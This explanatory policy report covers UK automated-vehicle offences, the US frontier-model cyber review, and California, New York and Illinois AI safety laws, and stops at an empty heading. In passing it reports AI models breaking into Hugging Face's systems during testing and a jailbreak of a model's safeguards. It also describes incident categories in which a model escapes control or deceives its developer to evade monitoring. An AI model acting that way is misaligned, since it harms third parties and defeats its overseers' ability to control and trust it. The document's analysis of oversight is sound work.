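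Several companies wanted prosecutors to have to prove knowledge or intent. This is the usual way to protect people who make honest mistakes, but it can be very hard to apply to a large organisation. The engineer who saw a failure and the lawyer who signed the application may never have spoken, so perhaps nobody intended to deceive. The Law Commissions recommended that the company should have to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it had taken proper precautions. They reasoned that only the company could produce evidence of those precautions. The drawback is that a company can commit a serious crime through poor record-keeping, but without this rule a company could protect itself by keeping its lawyers ignorant of failures.

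### A developer that leaves out failed simulations

Suppose a developer simulates 10,000 encounters with a pedestrian lying in the road, and the car fails to stop in 150 of them. The developer's engineers attribute the failures to the simulator and discard those runs. In its application for authorisation, the developer reports 9,850 encounters and no failures.

If the regulations require applicants to submit all their simulation results, the developer has failed to provide required information. If they do not, prosecutors could argue that the application is misleading, even though every figure in it is accurate, because a reader would assume that it covered all the runs. The case would be less clear if the application had described the 9,850 runs as a selection. The Act does not create a general duty to volunteer test results, so much depends on the wording of the regulations.

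The missing runs would almost certainly affect a reasonable observer's assessment. If the runs are independent, a record of no failures in 9,850 supports 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about

3 / 9,850 ≈ 0.03%, or 1 in 3,300.

The full results give

150 / 10,000 = 1.5%, or 1 in 67,

which is about 50 times higher. The engineers may be right about the simulator. In that case the true failure rate could be low, but the reviewer would need to see the discarded runs to check their explanation.

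To defend itself, the developer would have to prove that it took all reasonable precautions. A written rule for deciding when a run was invalid, adopted before the tests, would help, as would a record of an independent engineer applying it to all 150 runs. The defence would be weak if the company discarded only failures and never checked whether the same simulator fault had produced some of the passes. A senior manager who knew what the engineers had done and let the application go ahead could also be guilty.

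If the government authorises the car and it then kills someone lying in the road, the developer could face the aggravated charge, because the omitted runs pointed to this danger. The developer probably could not face that charge if the car had instead hit a bus at a junction, because that would be a different kind of incident. It would also have a defence if it had corrected the fault before the crash, so that the omission no longer had any significant effect on the risk.

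### Where the Act stood in late 2026

None of this can happen until the government finishes setting up the system. Wright, Argo and Machin (2026) note in *UK government's call for evidence on automated vehicle regulation* that almost all of the Act's provisions depend on secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act. The government gathered evidence for these rules between December 2025 and March 2026. At the end of May, the official text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* still marked all of Part 1, which contains the authorisation test and the offences, as not in force.

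The consultation on the safety principles closed on 9 September 2026, according to *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* by the law firm CMS. The firm expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first statement of principles before it can take effect. The industry group ITS UK, in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), supported the draft as a sensible foundation.

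The passenger permit scheme started earlier, on 15 May 2026, and allows driverless pilots. To help officials assess applications for commercial pilots, two government agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use for human learners. But by early September no operator had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London, as Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*.

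Uber and Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September under older rules. TfL licensed their cars as private hire vehicles, so a licensed driver must sit behind the wheel and remain legally responsible. TfL approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year trial, according to *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026). The trial will produce evidence about how the cars perform on London's streets, but TfL did not have to decide whether they could operate without a driver.

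TfL will face that decision when a company asks for its consent to a driverless service. In October the London Assembly Transport Committee reported that TfL had promised guidance on how it would decide but had given no date. The committee questioned whether operators' safety claims, which rest on studies in American cities, would hold in London. It also heard no convincing plans for protecting passengers during an assault or medical emergency, which are among the risks the draft safety principles leave to other parts of the system.

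## The US federal review of frontier models: a test of hacking ability

The main US federal review of frontier models is voluntary, so it creates no offence like the one in Britain, where prosecutors will be able to charge a company that leaves required safety information out of an application. President Trump set up the review on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, and it covers models selected for their skill at hacking. Ten days later his administration used a separate power to force two of Anthropic's models off the market, and it then asked OpenAI to limit the release of one of its models. Critics have since questioned whether a leading developer can really refuse to take part in the review.

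### What the order provides

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Defense 60 days to prepare a benchmark and a framework.

The benchmark is a classified process for assessing AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities", which the order does not define. Officials also set a threshold, and a model above it becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and helps protect government networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The threshold is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and officials will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

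The framework is voluntary. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development would be designated;
- give the government access to a designated model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, which get the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

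The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The order sets no interval between the release to partners and the public release. If officials receive a model on 1 March and the partners receive it on 31 March, the public might get it in April or much later.

Early access suits the risk of hacking because a bank that gets a model before criminals do can use it to find and repair weaknesses in its own software. It would offer less protection against a model that helps people make pathogens, since a hospital can't develop and distribute a vaccine in a few weeks.

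The length of the access period was a compromise. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The section on frontier models ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That clause limits only its own section. Elsewhere the order preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department soon used one. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not rely on it to sue if the NSA misjudged a model.

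The order also doesn't set a standard for release. It determines which models officials may see early, but it doesn't specify what they should look for during the 30 days or what should happen if they find something alarming.

### Dangerous models that the test would miss

Because designation depends on hacking ability, a model can be dangerous in another way and never enter the review. If a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen but could not break into a well-defended server, the NSA Director would have no basis under the order for designating it, so the access period would not apply. Officials with access to a designated model could also test its knowledge of biology, but the order doesn't require them to.

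How often this would happen depends on how closely the two abilities go together. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 new models could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. Suppose also that 80 of those 100 are above the hacking threshold, along with 180 of the other 900. The NSA would then leave 740 models undesignated, of which 20 are biologically dangerous:

20 / 740 ≈ 2.7%.

A model that fell below the threshold would have a 2.7% chance of being biologically dangerous, down from 10% before the test. The hacking test would therefore help screen for biological danger, which it was never meant to measure, though it would still miss a fifth of the dangerous models. If hacking ability and biological ability were unrelated, and the NSA designated 26% of the biologically dangerous models and 26% of the rest, the chance would stay at 10%.

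These numbers are invented, but general-purpose models probably resemble the first case, since developers tend to improve coding and scientific reasoning together. A model trained mainly on genetic sequences would not resemble it. A developer could also separate the two abilities by removing hacking material from a model's training data and keeping the biology material.

For loss of human control, the test has a different weakness. A hacking benchmark measures what a model can do when asked, so two models could get the same score even if only one of them would break into a computer without being asked. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic later disclosed three similar breaches by its own models (Forlini, 2026). Nolan (2026) reported in August that Meta had become the third major developer to disclose a breach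 during safety testing. A breach like Meta's can happen before a company is ready to release a model, so a review that starts 30 days before a planned release may come too late to prevent it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes a wider shift in federal policy. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump rescinded, focused more on safety, including whether AI systems act in line with human values. The new order is mainly about security, particularly against cyberattacks.

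### The CAISI agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests for some of the hazards that the order leaves out. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Under these agreements, developers regularly supply unreleased versions of their models, and CAISI evaluates risks including cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous capabilities, as reported in JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch*.

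A defender of the order could therefore say that biology and loss of control are CAISI's job, much as California's passenger regulator said that road safety was the DMV's, and this would be a good answer if CAISI had reached a finding on the model in question. But CAISI's agreements give it only access to models, without the power to stop a release, while the DMV can refuse or suspend a permit. The agreements also do not cover every developer. Meta was not among the five companies named by May.

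The Congressional Research Service adds that the earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Outsiders would not be able to tell whether CAISI had found a serious biological risk in a model and warned the White House, or had never tested that model for biological risks. The order has officials consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director, when they design the benchmark and the framework, but it doesn't make designation or release depend on CAISI's findings.

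### Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It reportedly could not check users' nationalities in real time (EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

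The letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. According to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, Amazon had shared a report with the administration about a jailbreak of Mythos 5, meaning a way around the model's safeguards, that threatened national security. The White House was reportedly worried about China's access to the model.

Two weeks later, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

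| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government action | Export control directive, 12 June | Request for a limited release, reported on 25 June |
| Legal force | Binding | None that either side has cited |
| Reported concern | A jailbreak, and access by China | Cybersecurity risks |
| Immediate effect | All customers lost access | Limited preview from 26 June |
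| End | Controls lifted on 30 June | General release on 9 July |

The government approved customers for the GPT-5.6 preview case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the government cleared the wider launch after technical testing and talks with OpenAI's executives. Officials worked with Anthropic to strengthen security, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls after 18 days. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that it would begin restoring access the next day.

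The order's benchmark is meant to measure how well a model can hack, but the reported reason for acting against Anthropic concerned its safeguards. Amazon's report was about whether those safeguards would keep people from using the models' hacking ability. Someone can find a way around a model's safeguards without changing its benchmark score. The government also learned of the problem from another company, after Anthropic had released the models. Whether Anthropic already knew about the jailbreak is not public, so it may not have withheld information.

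Export controls were an awkward tool for this hazard because they limit foreigners' access to a technology. An American criminal with the same jailbreak could do as much damage, but the directive did not bar Americans from using the models. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users.

### Whether the scheme works as a licence

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the government now decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who may use it early and when the public gets it. On its view, these steps together amount to a licence, though no single one does. OpenAI agreed to a request it had good reason to fear refusing, having seen a competitor lose its two best products in one evening.

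OpenAI's statements partly support this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had planned an open one. But OpenAI also presented the preview as part of its continuing work with the government. It may also have agreed for other reasons, such as to keep the government as a customer or to avoid blame if criminals misused the model. One company's response to one request cannot show what would happen to a developer that refused.

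The Center for American Progress also calls the administration's actions a stark contradiction of the order. That overstates the conflict with the text, since the clause against licensing covers only its own section and the Commerce Department acted under export law. Still, the directive made the assurance much less valuable, because a developer that declines the voluntary review has no guarantee that officials won't restrict its model by other means.

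For the few leading companies, the arrangement probably works like a licence, but without the features that let people check a licensing decision. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refuses a licence, people can compare the refusal with a rule, and a court can examine the decision. A company that agrees to wait has no refusal to appeal. The delay also affects its competitors and customers, who have even less to challenge.

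The lack of published criteria also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving its own party early access to a model before an election, or holding back one company's model while allowing a rival's. It offers no evidence that either has happened, and accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

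### What the August framework reportedly contains

The White House said in early August that it had finished the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and on 4 August officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the same day that only participating companies would get the details.

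Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models with "state-of-the-art capabilities" and "national security risks", but does not clearly define either term. During the 30 days, developers or officials would have to store the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log everyone who did. Officials from several offices would take part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the planned release.

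That last request matters because if a company submits an early version and keeps training it, officials will have tested a weaker model than the one the public gets. Even a nearly finished model can change if the developer later adjusts its safeguards, which were reportedly the main concern with Mythos 5.

The reported definition may be wider than the order's, because national security risks also include biological weapons. But *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites sources who described a framework for vetting cybersecurity risks. Both accounts could be accurate if officials took a broad phrase from national security law but meant only hacking.

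The reported definition is narrower in another respect. Whether a model is "state-of-the-art" depends on how it compares with other models, while the order's threshold depends on the model's own abilities. If a model released in 2026 is over the hacking threshold and a smaller company builds an equally capable one in 2027, the second model would be just as useful to a criminal but might no longer count as state-of-the-art. Sources told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems would probably be left out.

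According to both reports, the framework exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The order's text contains no such exemption. There are some arguments for an exemption. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models do not yet match the best American closed ones, and that many come from Chinese developers, who would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA. Once a developer has published a model's weights, officials cannot recall every copy.

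That last fact is a better argument for reviewing open models before release than for exempting them. Anthropic could switch off Mythos 5 within hours, but a company that has published a model's weights cannot do the same. The capability gap also only delays the problem, because open models will later be able to reach any given level of hacking ability that closed models reach first. The review is voluntary, so American developers can release open models without taking part.

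### Attempts to obtain the text

By early November 2026 the White House had still not published the framework. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested it in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four agencies on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the group acted because the public did not know what the framework contained, which companies took part or what law authorised it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right also wanted the text published.

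The two sides reached an agreement in September about which records the government would look for. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the official index:

| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a cybersecurity information-sharing law; privileged advice |
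| A draft executive order from May, which discusses legal authority | 7 | Privileged advice |
| 28 messages naming trusted partners cleared for early access | 46 | National security; the same information-sharing law; confidential business information |

The national security exemption applies only to information that the government has properly classified. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and in August a White House official defended keeping the framework private in terms that implied it was unclassified. Officials may have classified all or part of it since then, though they also said they could not reasonably separate out any part for release. A judge can inspect the documents privately and decide whether the exemptions apply. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on them.

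According to the index, the messages naming trusted partners began on 25 June, the day news of the request to OpenAI broke and five weeks before the date on the framework. The government was therefore clearing companies for early access to a covered model before it had finished writing the rules for choosing them.

### Measurable risks and secret tests

Hacking is a sensible place to begin. Testers can give a model a copy of a vulnerable computer system and see whether it breaks in, and the result is usually clear. For biological weapons, they can't safely ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they rely on substitutes such as written questions and harmless laboratory tasks, which are harder to interpret. The danger from hacking was also immediate, as Anthropic had announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in April. And the NSA's staff understand this kind of risk better than most.

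Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the standards guiding the evaluations are classified. Some secrecy is reasonable. If the tasks leaked, a developer that wanted to avoid designation could train its model to fail them while keeping its other hacking skills. Foreign governments might also learn from the tasks which software flaws the NSA knows about.

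These arguments justify hiding the tasks and perhaps the exact threshold, but not which hazards the review covers, whether officials examine a model's safeguards, or what happens when they find a problem. Examiners similarly publish a syllabus without publishing the questions. The framework is mostly meant to cover matters like confidentiality, access and the choice of partners, so publishing much of it should not help anyone cheat.

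As things stand, a report that the White House has "cleared" a model could mean that:

- the model scored below the hacking threshold;
- it scored above the threshold, but its safeguards resisted the testers;
- its safeguards failed, but the government thought trusted partners had had enough time to repair their systems;
- officials had concerns and lacked the power or the will to press them.

The second meaning would be fairly strong evidence about hacking, and the fourth would be a warning. None of the meanings is a finding about biological misuse. A company deciding whether to use the model, or a foreign government deciding whether to allow it, would want to know which one applied. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that it was not even clear whether the framework stopped developers from sharing their models with other governments.

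Secrecy also affects competition, because a company that has read the rules can plan its launch around them, while smaller developers may not know whether their models are covered. Nvidia attended the August meeting, but open-source developers largely missed the preview, according to Stan. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision not to publish the rules "baffling".

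The administration generally argues that cooperation works better than regulation. *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026) reports that Sean Cairncross, who holds that office, warned against overregulating AI and called for closer work with industry, partly to compete with China. Companies may speak more freely to officials who aren't building a case against them, but they may also find it easier to say nothing.

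The federal review is stronger on that point than one that relies on a company's own test results, because the government runs its own tests and a developer cannot show it one pass and hide four failures. But access to the model doesn't give the government the developer's records, which might describe a breach during internal testing or a safeguard that failed for one user in a thousand. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies taking part may face probing questions about training data and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The order doesn't oblige them to answer. A company that lied to officials about something material could be guilty of a federal crime, but courts have generally treated silence as criminal concealment only where there was a legal duty to speak.

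### Proposals in Congress

Congress could create such a duty and could also give the government explicit power to stop a release. After the June directive, Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress also wants a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. It mentions the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to deal with some of these issues.

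Representatives Obernolte and Trahan wrote a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) places it in the same week of June as the executive order. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that combined a duty of care for developers with a power to block "unsafe" models. Anthropic circulated its own draft in October. Any of these might override state laws such as California's, which require safety reports rather than approval.

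Proposals differ in the hazards they cover. Anthropic's draft defines the danger by the size of the harm, so it could cover a cyberattack, an epidemic or a model that had escaped control. A duty of care is broader still, since it normally extends to any harm a reasonable company would foresee. The Congressional Research Service says the Obernolte–Trahan draft outlines security testing of frontier models, along with frameworks for transparency and assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, an earlier Senate bill, lists specific hazards, including scheming and loss of control. With such a list, evaluators know what to test for, but lawmakers have to remember to update it.

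Under the executive order, the NSA Director makes the key judgement. The Risk Evaluation Act would give the work to a new programme in the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories have long experience with nuclear weapons and some with biology. The choice of agency affects the scope of the review, since each agency will be best at finding the hazards it already understands. Under a duty of care, no one has to evaluate the system before release. Instead, a court usually decides after an injury whether the company was careful enough.

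The Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to hand over information on request, including a model's code, training data and weights. This is much more access than the executive order provides, though officials would still have to know what to ask for. The transparency provisions in the Obernolte–Trahan draft could help both outsiders and the government if they required developers to publish unfavourable results. Under a duty of care, documents usually become available only after someone sues and obtains them through the court.

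The Senate negotiators' and Anthropic's proposals differ most clearly on what the government must show. The negotiators' standard, "unsafe," could cover almost any serious danger, which would give officials a lot of freedom to act, including unfairly. Anthropic's draft would require an imminent threat of very costly damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people.

The word "imminent" may matter more than the size of the harm. Suppose officials believe that a model has a 2% chance of helping someone start an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The expected number of deaths is

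0.02 × 100,000 = 2,000,

or 40 times the 50-person threshold. Yet a 2% chance of an attack at some unknown date probably isn't an imminent threat in the ordinary sense, so the government might have to allow the release. Officials might find it easier to meet the test for hacking, where they can demonstrate a working attack on a real system. A law written for every catastrophic hazard could then end up, in practice, stopping mainly the models that are good at hacking.

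A demanding standard protects developers from weak or politically motivated interventions. The June directive shows why they might want that protection, since Anthropic lost two products without being told exactly what was wrong with them. But if officials have to prove the danger, a developer benefits from gaps in its own disclosures. In nuclear licensing, by contrast, the company has to show that its plant is safe. A blocking power like the one in Anthropic's draft would work much better if developers also had to report dangerous test results promptly, before release.

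## California, New York and Illinois: safety reports in place of approval

California already requires AI developers to report some dangers to the state, and New York and Illinois will do the same from 2027. None of the three laws lets officials block a model that its developer considers ready to deploy. A large developer writes its own safety framework, publishes a report on each new model and notifies officials of serious incidents. The state can sue a developer that breaks its framework or misleads people about the risks.

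### How the laws work without a licence

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, is a milder successor to the vetoed SB 1047, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) explains. New York and Illinois took most of the wording of their own acts from it. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) contains the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is usually called SB 315.

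A framework has to cover, among other things, how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The laws don't set the danger thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough. They require the developer to comply with whatever it has published, so its commitments are harder to enforce if they are vague.

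A developer can also change the promises in its framework, and it has 30 days to publish any material change with a justification. It could therefore relax a safeguard, release a model the next day and publish the new framework almost a month later. The report on the new model might alert readers sooner, since it must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. But the developer can publish that report when it releases the model, which is too late for criticism to affect the launch.

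*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench bad policies, but waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed. California therefore lets companies design their own risk management, because they have much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose evidence the government can check. AEI also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, since the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This approach depends on the government checking the evidence, but California officials mostly receive summaries.

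| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
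| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### Which models and harms the laws cover

All three laws apply to general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need

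10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds,

or almost 8,000 years. A data centre with 100,000 such chips would need about a month.

Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish basic facts about it, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but a smaller company that can train such a big model may be at the frontier.

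The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
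- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people could find in similar form elsewhere, and from lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

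Anthropic's draft federal bill uses the same two figures, but the state laws don't require the danger to be imminent. That lower bar is easier to justify in the state laws, because a developer that reaches it has to assess and report the risk but can still release the model.

Harm that chatbots do to individual users falls outside the definition. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that at least eight states had already sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT hurts children, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to kill themselves. Sixty deaths that a chatbot contributed to in separate conversations would not count as a single incident, and giving bad advice is not one of the three listed routes.

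The case for leaving these harms out is that other laws can deal with them. The law firm Fisher Phillips contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws, which focus on bias, discrimination or consumer deception. In Illinois, a separate bill, *HB4705*, would cover chatbot providers and child protection. The eight lawsuits show that states have other powers over chatbots, although the states are using them after the alleged harm.

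The definition also leaves out most hacking that a person directs. If a criminal guided a model step by step through a $2 billion attack on a payment network, the model would be under human oversight, so the attack would not fit the second route. It would fit the third only if the model had escaped someone's control. California's legislative findings give no specific reason for this limit, only the general principle that intervention should be targeted and should balance the technology's benefits against its material risks. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) explains the law's limits differently, reporting that legislators weakened it after lobbying by the technology industry. The federal review tests for hacking ability, but no state requires a developer to go through it.

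The rules partly cover models that a company uses only internally. "Deploying" a model means making it available to a third party, so a developer doesn't have to publish a report on such a model. But the definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing, storing and using a model. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also send the state confidential summaries of its assessments of these risks.

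### What became of New York's ban

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of very serious harm. Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Hochul and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed that she would sign it and the legislature would then pass a second bill to change it. She signed the first bill on 19 December 2025 and the second on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The second bill repealed the original provisions, and their replacements do not include the ban on releasing such models.

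The original text was to take effect about 19 March, 90 days after becoming law, so the ban may have been in force for about a week.

Suppose a developer finds that its model gives novices substantial help with making a pathogen, says so in its report and releases the model anyway. If its framework allows the release, the developer has complied with all three current laws. Under New York's original text, the state could have argued in court that the release itself was illegal.

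There were reasonable objections to the ban. No official would have examined the model before release, so the developer would have had to judge whether the risk was unreasonable and might have learned only afterward that a court disagreed. It is also hard for engineers to test whether a risk is "unreasonable". Still, courts apply similar standards to other dangerous products, and fear of a lawsuit might have stopped a release in an extreme case like this one.

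New York's final law goes further than California's in some ways. The new office in its Department of Financial Services can write regulations that require more reporting. A large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, and Illinois has a similar rule. The statement is a precondition, as a licence would be, but the items the laws list for it are the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day.

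### How unpublished information can reach the state

| Route | Trigger | Who sees the information | Does it arrive before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original of a redacted document | The developer redacts something it publishes | Illinois's auditor; state investigators who obtain it | Rarely |
| Summary of internal risks | A schedule, normally every three months | State officials, in confidence | Possibly |
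| Incident report | A "critical safety incident" | State officials, in confidence | Only if the incident happens first |
| Penalty for a misleading statement | The attorney general discovers the statement and sues | The attorney general and a court | Usually not |
| Whistleblower's report | An employee reasonably suspects a grave danger or a violation | The attorney general, a federal authority or managers | Possibly |
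| Illinois audit | A yearly schedule from 2028 | The auditor in full; the state and public with redactions | Only by chance |

Developers may redact published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the secret, and keep the original for five years. Nobody approves redactions in advance, and the laws don't give officials a right to inspect the originals on request. The duty to keep the originals mainly helps later investigators, who can demand a document that the developer should still have.

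The summaries of internal risks can arrive earlier if the company uses a model internally before releasing it. Developers can arrange to report less often than every three months. New York and Illinois must agree to the new schedule, while in California the developer only has to choose a reasonable one and notify the state. Even if a summary alarms officials, these laws give them no power to delay the model. California's officials may also have trouble sharing the summaries with other parts of government, because SB 53 expressly lets them share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports but doesn't mention the summaries. New York's law allows its office to share them.

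Incident reports cover four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a person is hurt or killed as a result;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this injures or kills someone;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

The last kind requires no injury, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. For other incidents, California allows 15 days, much longer than the two working days the nuclear regulator allows.

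The ban on materially misleading statements could deter selective reporting, such as running five tests and summarising only the one with a reassuring result. But the laws excuse a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, whereas good faith was no defence in the North Anna nuclear case. The ban covers only statements, so a developer that doesn't disclose a hazard breaks the law only if another provision requires disclosure. The penalty for a first violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

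An employee can warn officials without waiting for a deadline or an incident. SB 53 forbids developers to silence or punish a covered employee who reports a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows in court that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

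California's AI law protects only whistleblowers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes this narrow eligibility to late amendments. The state's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation. An engineer outside the safety team has much less protection when reporting a danger that breaks no law. A developer can create serious dangers without breaking the AI law, because that law lets developers write their own safety rules. Illinois protects the same group of employees and also lets them report to its emergency management agency.

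Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's main requirements, including following its own framework, and must have access to all reasonably necessary materials, without redactions. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Lawmakers amended the provisions on auditors' qualifications and proprietary information after Anthropic and others raised concerns, according to Rewind 93.5, a local radio station.

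State officials see less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to officials. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it. If the auditor describes a serious problem, the developer can remove part of the description if secrecy is necessary for one of the permitted reasons.

The audit is also a check of compliance, so an auditor could truthfully report that a developer had followed a weak framework perfectly. Because the audit is annual, the auditor might not review a model released in February until December. The audit may be more useful for checking how developers use models internally, since that use continues all year. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that most outside evaluators have tested models through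 external interfaces, which reveal little about a company's own systems.

### The disputes of 2026

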